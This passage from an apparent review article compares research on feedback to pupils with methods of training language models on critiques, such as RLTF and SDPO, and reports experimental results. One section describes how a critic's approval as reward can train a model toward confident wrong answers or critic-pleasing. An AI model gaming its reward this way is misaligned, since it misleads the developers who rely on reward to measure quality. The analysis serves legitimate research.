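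More information can also make feedback worse. Hattie and Timperley describe a 1985 experiment in which students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Some students received only the correct answer. Others also received a discussion of the wrong options, and some of these went back through the passage to see why an option was wrong. Those given only the correct answer did best later. The experimenters suggested that going over the wrong options may have made students more likely to remember them. Students who had been confident in their answers used feedback well regardless of its complexity.

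Hattie and Timperley distinguish misunderstanding something from not knowing it. Feedback helps most when a student is confident in a wrong answer, because the surprise makes her study the correction for longer. A student who was only guessing has little knowledge to connect the correction to, so they recommend teaching her more instead of giving her more feedback.

### Adding a grade to a comment

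In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) tested what happens when a pupil gets a grade as well as a comment. She randomly assigned twelve classes of Israeli fifth- and sixth-grade pupils to receive a comment, a grade or both, and analysed the results of 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. The pupils made words from a set of letters and did tests of creative thinking, such as listing uses for everyday objects.

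The comment was a single sentence. It might tell a pupil that she had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps find more long ones. The grade was a number from 40 to 99 that showed how she had done compared with her classmates. Pupils received feedback after the first and second sessions. Before the last session, the experimenters told them that nobody would evaluate their new work. These are the average scores on the word task:

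| Feedback | High achievers: first session | High achievers: last session | Low achievers: first session | Low achievers: last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Grade | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Grade and comment | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Pupils who received both a grade and a comment got the same kind of comment as the comments-only group, so the grade was the only planned difference between the two groups. Scores rose with comments alone but fell when a grade was added, ending even lower than with a grade alone. On the creative task, the comments-only group again did best, and the other two groups had similar results.

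The grade seems to have drawn attention away from the comment. When Butler asked pupils to recall their feedback, 84% of those who had received only a comment remembered all of it, while only 45% of those who had also received a grade remembered any part of the comment. Among pupils whose comment suggested more long words, over 90% of the comment-only group wrote more of them in the last session, compared with 35% of the group that also had grades. Most of the pupils with grades had apparently not used the advice, since the share who wrote more long words was not much lower among those whose comment had suggested short words.

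Part of the effect may also be that pupils tried less hard, though they may still have known how to do the task. In the middle session, when pupils still expected another grade, high achievers who received only grades did about as well on the word task as those who received comments. The grades-only group's scores fell once no more grades were coming. These pupils also asked for fewer extra tasks at the end, averaging 3.5 on a scale up to 7, compared with 6.5 for high achievers who had received comments.

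Every pupil in this experiment received some feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the grades did harm or whether scores would have fallen anyway as the tasks became familiar. *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler and Nisan, 1986) describes an earlier experiment that included a group without feedback. According to Butler, comments improved performance compared with both grades and no feedback. Hattie and Timperley report that in her 1987 study of 200 pupils, *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation*, grades made pupils more involved but left their performance about the same as no feedback. It is therefore safer to conclude that a grade can cancel the benefit of a comment than that grades in themselves lower performance.

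### Praise for ability and praise for effort

In the best-known experiment on praise, reported in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) gave 128 fifth graders ten pattern puzzles and told all of them that they had done very well. The experimenters then told some children that they must be smart at these problems, told others that they must have worked hard, and said nothing more to the rest. The groups were otherwise treated the same. All the children then tried a much harder set and were told that they had done a lot worse. The last set was about as difficult as the first.

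The children praised for being smart solved an average of 0.92 fewer puzzles in the last set than in the first. Those praised for hard work solved 1.21 more, and those given no extra praise solved 0.13 more. The gap between the two kinds of praise is about 1.3 standard deviations, larger than even the average effect of high-information feedback. Children praised for being smart were also more likely to blame their failure on a lack of ability.

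In a second experiment, Mueller and Dweck asked children about the puzzles before any failure, and the groups enjoyed them equally and were equally keen to continue. But 69% of the children praised for being smart already preferred problems that would let them do well or look clever to problems they would learn a lot from, compared with 12% of those praised for effort. Mueller and Dweck argue that praise for ability teaches children to treat their results as a measure of their intelligence, which harms them only when the results are bad.

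Later experiments have mostly failed to find effects of this size. *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019) reports three studies with 624 Chinese children. The first closely copied the original and found a barely significant effect on performance (p = .049) and no effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and attribution. Li and Bates's earlier draft, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, puts the performance gap in the first study at about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fifth of the gap in the original. The other two studies found no benefit from praising effort.

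Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children’s Failure Attribution*, found mixed results among 103 fifth graders. Children praised for ability prepared more excuses in advance for doing badly, which suggests the praise had made failure more threatening. But they tended to blame failure on things other than their ability, the opposite of what Mueller and Dweck found.

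In *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues tested 150 American children aged seven and eight on online puzzles. They found no difference between the two kinds of praise in how much the children wanted to persist or how they rated themselves after failing. But each group had only 30 children, so the study could reliably detect only large effects. An exploratory comparison suggested that praise for effort led to more persistence than no praise. A small advantage for effort praise remains possible, but an effect of 1.3 standard deviations now looks very unlikely.

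These experiments also provide less evidence about process feedback than the term "process praise" suggests. Researchers, including Bennett-Pierre and colleagues, often use that term for praise of effort. But "You must have worked hard" does not describe a method or suggest a better one, so it tells a child no more about how to solve the next puzzle than "You must be smart" does.

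## Which explanations carry over from people to models

Research on pupils and employees can guide the training of models only where its explanations depend on something that models share with people. In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges and colleagues made an early attempt to adapt this research for language models. They complained that developers chose critiques by intuition and that each team described feedback in its own way, which made results hard to compare. They built a framework called FELT (feedback, errors, learner and task) from a review of fifteen influential works on feedback in education.

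### The FELT framework

Tasks differ in difficulty, in their instructions and in whether the answer is fixed or open-ended. The learner is the model, and models differ in what they already know and in whether they take in feedback through the prompt, imitation or reinforcement learning. Errors differ in kind and severity. A model that guessed may need only the missing fact, while one that keeps mixing British and American spelling needs more insistent correction.

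The source and timing of feedback matter less for a model than for a person. A pupil may react differently to a teacher and a classmate, but a model can tell who wrote a comment only from the text, so Borges and colleagues treat the source as part of the content. Delay alone has no effect on a model, because its weights stay the same in the meantime. The closest equivalent of delayed feedback is to have the model reflect on its answer before it sees the critique. The critic can then comment on both the answer and the reflection, and the model can learn from both comments.

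The framework divides content into four kinds. Learner status is what the model got right or wrong, as in "Incorrect." Goal content is the target, such as "minus 4%" in the price example. Procedural content is advice on what to do next time, including the comment about bases and the suggestion to test the answer on a price of 100. Peripheral content is other relevant information, such as a definition of a percentage. "This is weak work" would count as learner status with a negative tone.

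A critic can deliver any of these in ways that vary along ten dimensions, including how detailed the comment is, how much of it is new to the model, and whether it is positive or negative. One example of style opens with "Ha! That was a pitiful answer" and then gives much the same advice as the polite version.

Borges and colleagues expected all ten dimensions to affect models but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this. They thought any parts of the framework that failed later tests might show where models differ from people. They had already left out several human factors they thought did not apply to current models, including emotions, the wish to look competent, and a sense of control over the task.

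### Later tests of its dimensions

In one of the most direct tests, *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote six versions of feedback on biology questions for 321 Japanese high-school students. After a wrong answer, students who got a plain explanation corrected themselves 64% of the time, the highest rate of the six. Students whose feedback included praise, advanced information or a checklist of revision steps did so significantly less often. But more than half of the comments with praise lacked concrete advice on what to revise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of missing advice.

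*Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) kept a critique's score, main issue and recommendation fixed while changing its tone, format or amount of detail. Seven models then used the critiques to revise their own translations. Brief comments did less damage than detailed ones, but they didn't improve the translations. On an automatic quality scale, the unrevised translations averaged 83.5, compared with 83.3 for revisions after brief comments and 80.7 for revisions after detailed ones.

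Comments rewritten in a neutral tone led to scores almost two points higher than comments rewritten to sound positive or negative. Tone may explain the difference, but the rewriting sometimes changed the critique too. Of twelve negative versions checked, only seven fully preserved the original's issue, severity and recommendation.

Both experiments measured revision while the model could see the feedback. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) tested how the style of critiques affects training, using a method that puts a critique in the prompt and trains the model to produce answers that fit it. The average mathematics score was 35.3% after training with critiques in the precise style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with critiques in the looser style of ordinary users, compared with 27% for the untrained model. A precise critique probably also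 contains more information, so style may not be the cause of the difference.

### Ruling out wrong answers

The explanation from research on people that carries over best to models is that feedback helps learners reject wrong ideas. For example, a comment that two percentages have different bases rules out every method that simply adds them, whether a person or a model reads it. This depends on the information in the comment and the reader's ability to use it, but not on feelings or a sense of self.

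Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) express this idea mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the problem and drops those that conflict with the feedback. They measure difficulty by the longest possible run of attempts in which each new attempt is still uncertain. An attempt is uncertain if two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but disagree about whether it will succeed.

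Suppose a solution has $L$ steps and each step has $|S|$ options. The table shows how the difficulty grows with $L$ and $|S|$ under each kind of feedback, and its rough size for five steps with ten options each.

| Feedback | Growth in difficulty | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
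| The correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

With only a verdict, the learner may have to try every combination. If it knows where the first error is, it can keep the earlier steps and try the ten options for one step at a time. If it is given a correction, it doesn't have to search for the right option.

The result assumes that the learner can tell which hypotheses fit a comment, and that the comments on average favour the true hypothesis. A real model may not meet these assumptions. The theory covers learning from comments in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Whether the advantage reaches the weights depends on how much of the critique the training method keeps. Tayal and colleagues arrange methods on a scale from training on the full text of a critique to reducing it to a single number. A method that turns "the two changes multiply"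 into a reward of 0 gives the model no more information than "Incorrect" would.

Experiments on revision support the idea that information matters, with some qualifications. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) had models translate ordinary language into a formal notation for statements about timing. Models were 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points more accurate when told what was wrong than when told only that they were incorrect and should try again. The gap was largest for the two small models, with three and seven billion parameters.

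A stronger model may need less help. Yen and colleagues found that verdicts on code did little for two models but helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could work out why its code had failed. How informative feedback is therefore depends on what the model can already infer.

Adding written feedback can also make results worse. *MoMHa* (2026) had one model improve the software that controls another model's prompts and calls. With only scores to work from, its best accuracy was 41.0%. Adding written summaries lowered this to 34.9%, while full records of each run raised it to 57.0%. The likely reason is that the summaries hid which call had failed.

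People tend to abandon a sound rule after one wrong prediction, but this tendency should partly disappear when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. One unlucky result makes the model only slightly less likely to use the rule, and over many attempts a rule that is usually right gets more reward than the alternatives. This protection doesn't apply when a model revises an answer, and it may drop a sound line of reasoning as soon as it reads "Incorrect."

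### From self-esteem to the critic's approval

Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback that draws people's attention to themselves can hurt their performance by diverting mental resources from the task and causing distracting emotions. Neither effect has an obvious counterpart in a gradient update.

A model might still respond to insults in its prompt as people do, even without any self-esteem to protect. Models learn from human writing, in which people who are insulted often reply defensively or give up. The evidence on tone is too weak to show whether models imitate this. Extra text might also distract a model, which is one explanation Liu, Tomori and colleagues offer for the harm done by detailed comments. If distraction is the cause, the harm would depend on the amount of text rather than on whether it refers to the model itself.

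However, attention to the self also changes what people are trying to achieve. Kluger and DeNisi argue that people divert some of their effort to goals such as looking good, and that feedback without a clear goal increases the risk that they pursue something its giver did not intend. This part of the explanation needs no emotions. Suppose a critic's approval of output $y$ becomes the reward:

$$r(y) = q(y) + b(y)$$

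Here $q$ is the quality of the work, and $b$ is everything else that affects the critic's approval, such as length, confidence or agreement with the critic's views. Training raises the total and cannot separate the two parts.

If the model answers the price question ten times and every answer is equally wrong, $q$ is the same for all ten. If the critic gives higher marks to the answers that sound more confident, the differences in reward come entirely from $b$, and the update makes confident wrong answers more likely. The theory predicts that feedback harms people when it makes them care how they look, but the same harm can arise in a model because the reward measures how the work looks.

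An experiment with very small models shows that the choice of reward can matter even when no self is threatened. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) first trained models on speech addressed to children. They then built rewards from how parents respond and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Rewarding sentences whose structure parents tend to reuse in their replies raised the estimated probability that a generated sentence was grammatical by six to eight percentage points. Rewarding sentences that tend to draw warm responses, such as "that's amazing!", lowered it by three to four points and made the sentences longer.

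Parents' warmth may have little to do with grammar, in which case training a model to attract it would do little to make the model more grammatical. The experiment reduced every response to a number, so it tests what the reward measures rather than how a model interprets praise. None of the rewards based on parents' responses reliably improved scores on standard grammar tests either, so the models may have changed their output without learning general rules.

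### Help that later disappears

Many methods of training on critiques create the conditions for the crutch effect, because the critique is in the prompt during training but not when users ask questions.

A model may be even more prone to this problem than a person. Someone who follows a tutor's hints still does the exercise and may remember parts of it. An improvement that a model learns with the critique in its input can carry over to first attempts because both use the same weights, but the update doesn't guarantee this.

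A developer can change what the model learns by changing what the training prompts include. Tayal and colleagues describe training examples with three parts: the original input, a critique of the first answer, and the revised answer. If the critique stays in the prompt, the model learns to revise in response to critiques. Some early methods left the critique out and trained the model to produce the revised answer directly from the input. Self-distillation also aims to teach the model to produce the better answer without the critique. A developer could also remove critiques from a growing share of the training prompts.

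### Four responses to a gap

Only some of the four responses in Kluger and DeNisi's theory have counterparts in a model, and these differ between revision and training.

| Human response | During revision | In a training update |
|---|---|---|
| Change behaviour | The model rewrites its answer | The update makes outputs with higher rewards more likely |
| Lower the standard | The model solves an easier version of the task | No direct counterpart, because the developer sets the reward |
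| Abandon the standard | The model stops working on the problem | No counterpart |
| Reject the feedback | The model leaves its answer unchanged | No counterpart, because the model cannot refuse an update |

Reinforcement learning treats an output as good when it beats the model's own average, so a modest answer can produce a positive update in a weak model and a negative one in a strong model. The standard stays the same, because the highest reward still goes to the same answers and only the comparison changes. Something closer to a lowered standard can arise when one network both answers and judges. Training its answers also changes the weights it uses to judge, so it could become more lenient.

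When training stalls because every attempt gets the same reward, learning resumes as soon as one attempt does better than the rest, even though the model may seem to have given up.

Pupils can ignore a teacher who is wrong, though they sometimes also ignore good advice to protect their pride. A model in training cannot reject an update, and Tayal and colleagues warn that training on full critiques may teach it to follow them even when they are incorrect. The developer therefore has to check or filter the critiques before training on them.

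### Four predictions

The following predictions are inferences from research on people and from the way training works. Experiments on models could refute each of them.

1. **Explanations beat verdicts.** A correct explanation of an error should improve first-attempt performance on new problems more than a verdict does, provided that the model can use the explanation and the training method keeps its content. Developers can check the first condition beforehand by seeing whether the explanation improves a revision. If both conditions hold and models trained on verdicts still do as well, the prediction is wrong. A fair test has to separate the explanation from the correct answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses suitable variants for this: a critique without the answer, the answer without a critique, and a generic instruction to check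 the reasoning and redo it. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) similarly compares a verdict, a verdict with the answer, and a step-by-step critique.

2. **Comments on method transfer further than corrections.** The comment about bases applies to far more problems than "minus 4%" does. Midlothian Council's *making the most of feedback* similarly describes corrective feedback to pupils as "often specific and not generalizable". The prediction could fail because a model may see thousands of corrections and work out the method from them. It would be refuted if models trained on corrections did at least as well on unfamiliar types of problem as models trained on comments about method for the same tasks.

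3. **Help present only in training creates dependence unless the method prevents it.** Training with critiques in the prompt should improve answers that follow a critique more than first attempts. If first attempts usually improved just as much without any special measure, the first half of the prediction would be wrong. If methods such as self-distillation left the gap as wide as before, the second half would be.

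4. **Evaluative critique produces the most critic-pleasing.** Praise and blame contain little information about how to improve the work, so a larger share of what the model learns should concern the critic's tastes. To test this, developers would need to use the same critic for every kind of critique and compare its approval with an independent measure of quality. The prediction fails if approval outruns quality just as much when the critic explains specific errors. That could happen if the critic has mistaken views, because a detailed critique also gives the model more information about how to satisfy them.

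## How the words of a critique change the weights

Suppose the model again answers "zero" to the price question, and the critic writes: "The two changes multiply. 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so they do not cancel." An update can only make a piece of text more or less likely, so a developer has to choose which text this comment should affect, and researchers have tried several options.

| Method | Text whose probability changes | How the critique enters the update |
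|---|---|---|
| Imitate good revisions | The revised answer | Through the wording of the revision |
| Reward revisions (RLTF-SD) | The revised answer | Through the wording of the revision and its reward |
| Reread the first answer (SDPO) | Every possible next token in the first answer | Through the probabilities of a copy that has read the critique |
| Predict the critique (RLTF-FM) | The critique | As the text to produce |
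| Condition on the critique | The first answer | As part of the prompt |
| Score the answer | The first answer | As a number |

### Imitating the revised answer

In the simplest method, the model rewrites its answer with the critique in the prompt, a filter keeps the good revisions, and the developer fine-tunes the model to produce those revisions from the original question alone. Scheurer and colleagues trained models this way in 2022 and 2023, using human-written comments. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, the model criticised its own answers against a list of principles, revised them, and learned to give the revised answers directly.

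Song and colleagues write the update for the case where the filter keeps only correct revisions:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R(x_0, y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the question, $y_1$ is the revised answer, and $R$ is 1 if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise. The critique does not appear in the formula and matters only because it helped the model write $y_1$. A revision that reads "The changes multiply, so the price ends at 96, a fall of 4%" keeps most of the critic's explanation, while one that reads "minus 4%" keeps only the answer. Wrong revisions have a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. In Song and colleagues' tests, this method did worse than methods that also made wrong revisions less likely.

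A correct revision can also be a bad example to train on. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 800 of its own correct answers to mathematics problems. One version was trained on answers the model wrote unaided, which averaged about 12,000 tokens. The other was trained on answers it wrote with a full solution in its prompt, which averaged about 2,000 tokens. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% before training to 51.0% in the version trained on unaided answers and 20.2% in the version trained on aided ones.

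Every answer in both sets was correct, so filtering for correctness could not have prevented the damage. The aided answers left out work that the model needed to do when it had no solution available. A short critique reveals less than a full solution and may do less harm.

### Rewarding revisions against the first attempt

Song and colleagues call their general approach reinforcement learning from text feedback, or RLTF. Their self-distillation method, RLTF-SD, replaces the filter with a comparison. The model makes eight attempts at each question, the critic comments on each attempt, the model revises each one, and a grader scores both versions. The update for each revision is

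$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(x_0, y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

where $R - b$ takes the place of the factor $A$, and $b$ is a baseline, the average reward that a revision has to beat.

The usual baseline would be the average reward of the eight revisions, but this works badly when the critic is good. Suppose each revision has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all eight are correct is

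$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

In that case every reward is 1, so the average is 1 and $R - b$ is zero for every revision. This would happen about two-thirds of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from its eight correct revisions, even if all its first attempts had been wrong.

RLTF-SD avoids this by averaging the rewards of the first attempts instead. If two of the eight first attempts were correct, $b$ is 0.25, and each correct revision has a weight of 0.75. The weight shrinks as the model improves, falling to 0.125 when seven of the eight first attempts are correct and to zero when all eight are correct and critique is unnecessary. In Song and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles and mathematics, this baseline led to better first attempts than the usual one.

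The formula treats the revisions as answers to the original question, although the model wrote them from the longer prompt. An exact correction would multiply each term by the ratio of the revision's probabilities under the two prompts. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and on AIME problems its natural logarithm averaged 142, which corresponds to a factor of about $10^{62}$. A few extreme answers would have dominated the training, so Song and colleagues left the correction out and accepted some bias.

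### Rereading the first answer

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter and colleagues, introduces a method called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) that needs no revised answer. The model writes an answer $y$ and gets feedback $f$, such as an error message. The software then adds $f$ to the prompt and has the same model reread $y$. At each position, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, now that it has the feedback. Researchers call the copy with the feedback the teacher and the copy without it the student. Training reduces the difference between them:

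$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before position $t$. The update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, which it treats as fixed. Otherwise, it could also reduce the divergence by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

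Each possible next token $v$ has its own version of the factor $A$ from ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the answer so far is "The net change is", and the student assigns "zero" a probability of 0.7 and "minus" 0.2. Given the critic's comment, the teacher assigns them 0.05 and 0.9. $A$ is then about −2.6 for "zero" and +1.5 for "minus". The comment hardly affects the words "The net change is", so $A$ stays near 0 for those words. Training on a score alone would push down every token of the wrong answer equally.

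Hübotter and colleagues show this with a small programming task. They asked a model for code that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It wrote a correct function and received the feedback "Don't include n." When the teacher reread the code with this feedback, its token probabilities differed from the original model's mainly in the part that sets the end of the range, even though the feedback contained no corrected code.

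One weakness is that the teacher has to assign probabilities as it rereads the student's answer, and cannot first work out where the mistake is. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier research in which finding an error in a chain of reasoning itself required reasoning. RLTF-SD lets the model think through a new answer, but the model then learns from the critique only what that answer contains. RLTF-SD also checks each revision against a reward, whereas the SDPO formula pulls the student towards the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

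### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' second method, RLTF-FM (feedback modelling), trains the model to write the critique. It adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

The update makes the critic's comment $c$ more likely given the question $x$ and the model's own answer $y$. Every word of the comment therefore contributes to the gradient, including any mistakes and habits of style.

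Song and colleagues argue that learning to write critiques can improve a model's answers because the same weights produce both, and because critiques, which are available after every attempt, provide information when rewards don't. If a model succeeds on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attempts, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. Their untrained model solved 5.8% of the puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, or about one in 17, and one in a thousand of the puzzles with grids of ones and zeros.

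The mathematical analysis shows that training a model to predict critiques can change parts of its internal representation that rare successes barely affect. The analysis covers only a simplified model early in training, and it does not prove that these changes raise the reward. The evidence that the method improves answers comes from the experiments.

A model trained this way can also criticise its own work when no critic is available. Repeated self-critique improved its answers further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

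### Conditioning on the critique

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, by Luo and colleagues, describes a method that trains the model to write the wrong answer, "zero", when the prompt contains a comment about a wrong answer, and the correct answer, "minus 4%", when it contains a comment about a correct one. A developer can later get a good answer by putting a favourable comment in the prompt. Song and colleagues describe this as treating feedback as a goal in hindsight.

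Bayes' rule shows what a model that learned this perfectly would do:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

The last factor is the probability that the critic would write comment $c$ about answer $y$. A favourable comment in the prompt therefore shifts the model towards answers that this critic would praise. If the critic often praises confident wrong answers, those become more likely too.

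This method uses both good and bad answers and needs no score. But the update depends only on the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to use a detail in the critique only if that detail helps it predict the answer. For example, the advice "test your answer on a price of 100" may have little effect when paired with an answer that contains no test.

### Reducing the critique to a score

The last option is to turn the critique into a number and use it as the reward. This discards the critic's explanation and gives every token in the answer the same $A$. Tayal and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, in which a grader scores each step of the reasoning. The scores show which step is wrong but not why.

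Scores are useful even though they lose the words of a critique. Tayal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on people's rankings of answers, did better than GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Scores are also easy to collect in large numbers, so a method that preserves more of the critique has to produce better first attempts than scores do to justify its extra expense.

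### Results with a much larger critic

Song and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and a critic with 235 billion parameters. The table shows first-attempt accuracy. "Multi-turn" means ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts with a critique between them.

| Test | Untrained | Reward only | Multi-turn | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (truth-tellers and liars) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
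| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix (grids of ones and zeros) | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

On the first two puzzles, both new methods reached more than twice the accuracy of training on rewards alone. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On MATH500 they were two to four percentage points, or four to eight with a different set of training problems. The AIME has only 30 problems, so an increase from 0.058 to 0.088 means about one more correct answer.

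This difference probably arises because each type of puzzle comes from a single generator. Song and colleagues trained on 19,800 puzzles of each type and tested on 200 more from the same source, so a critique of one puzzle often applies to the next. By contrast, a comment about a mistake in geometry does little to help with a problem in number theory.

Stories scored 6.83 out of 10 with reward alone, 8.80 with RLTF-SD and 8.40 with RLTF-FM. On a broader set of writing tasks with a different judge, the corresponding scores were 5.92, 6.71 and 6.39. Language models gave all these scores, so some of the gain could come from learning to please the critic.

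Multi-turn training does little for first attempts except on Binary Matrix, where the task is to find how far each cell in a grid is from the nearest zero. Training on rewards alone had almost no correct attempts to learn from at first, because a group of eight had less than a 1% chance of containing one. But that doesn't fully explain why multi-turn training did so well, since the untrained model was also right only one time in a thousand after a critique.

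One possibility is that the puzzle needs the same procedure every time, so a model that learns it while revising can also use it on a first attempt. In Knights and Knaves, a critique may reveal which assumption fails in one particular puzzle, and the model can't use that information on the next one. Song and colleagues give a single figure for each method, so luck in one training run could also have contributed.

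### Dependence on the critique

The experiment also measured accuracy after a critique, so it can test the prediction that help in training creates dependence. This table shows how much higher accuracy was after a critique than on the first attempt.

| Test | Multi-turn | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.284 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| Shortest Path | 0.452 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
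| Binary Matrix | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| MATH500 | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.204 |

After multi-turn training, the model solved 64% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles with a critique but only 35% without one. Both new methods made this gap much smaller, as predicted. But on MATH500, they left it as wide as before or slightly wider. The model did not become less reliant on the critic there, although its first attempts and revisions both improved.

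These gaps somewhat overstate the effect of the critique, because a second attempt can succeed without it. They also necessarily shrink as first attempts approach perfect accuracy. That may explain part of the change on the puzzles, but not the lack of change in mathematics, where the model still failed on more than 40% of its first attempts.

### How much comes from the stronger critic

A critic with almost thirty times as many parameters as the model can solve the problem itself and put the solution in its critique. Song and colleagues did not give the critic a reference solution, but they asked it for concrete hints, and some of these gave away the answer. In one example, the model's first answer was that a maze had no route to its destination. The critique listed every square on a valid route, and the revised answer followed it. In another, the critique corrected a sum by giving the right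 total.

When a revision copies a solution from the critic, which is a larger model, training on that revision is close to training on the larger model's own answers. RLTF-FM goes further by training the smaller model to reproduce what the larger one wrote. The results therefore don't show that the smaller model would have improved as much with a critic of its own size.

There is also evidence that the model did more than copy answers from the critiques. Before training, a critique raised its accuracy on Knights and Knaves only from 0.058 to 0.119 and made no difference on Shortest Path. If most critiques had contained an answer the model could repeat, its accuracy with a critique would have been much higher, so the model first had to learn how to use critiques.

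In a third example, the critic told the model that it had assumed one speaker was honest without proving it, but did not say who was lying. The model then identified all five speakers correctly in its revision, but none of the revision's fourteen steps worked out the answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so RLTF-SD would give this empty argument the same weight as a sound one.

Training the small model directly on the large model's solutions would show how much the critiques add to ordinary imitation. Using a critic no stronger than the small model would show how much it can improve without outside knowledge. Song and colleagues found that replacing the critiques with bare verdicts gave worse results, but this removed both the critic's solutions and its explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

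### SDPO without a stronger critic

SDPO is a better test of learning without outside knowledge, because its feedback comes from running the model's code or from the model's own successful attempts. If one attempt at a question succeeds, the teacher can use it when assessing the failed ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, another model with eight billion parameters, on programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with rewards alone. SDPO needed only a quarter as many generated answers to reach 41.2%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, a version of the imitation method, reached 42.7%. On science questions and tasks using software tools, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for rewards alone.

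To find out whether SDPO's gain came from the feedback itself or from giving each token its own value, the researchers averaged the token values into one number per answer. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat training on rewards, so both the feedback and the separate token values seem to matter.

SDPO depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. Its advantage grew with model size, and on a model with 1.5 billion parameters it did worse than training on rewards alone. The teacher also has to change slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher the student's latest weights at every step, training eventually broke down, so they used an average that followed the student's weights gradually.

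### What happened on new problems

The programming result has a serious limitation because Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems. During training, they did hold back half of the tests that check whether a program works. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on problems the models had not trained on.

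| Model | Reward only | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, SDPO raised accuracy by about 17 to 18 points, even on tests not used in training. The models had learned to solve those particular problems without getting better at programming in general. SDPO's early lead there also disappeared for the two Qwen models, which did better with rewards alone after about 160 training steps. The original comparison had stopped at around 80 steps.

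The results in science were similar. Models trained with SDPO and models trained on rewards alone reached about the same average accuracy in the area they were trained on. But training with SDPO on biology, chemistry, physics or materials science lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while training on rewards alone raised it by about one point. Tool use was an exception. Training on it with SDPO slightly raised accuracy in the other areas, while training on it with rewards alone slightly lowered it.

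Hübotter and colleagues had also checked for such losses with tests of general knowledge and instruction-following, and found that SDPO did slightly less damage than training on rewards alone. So whether SDPO appears to harm a model depends on which other abilities researchers measure.

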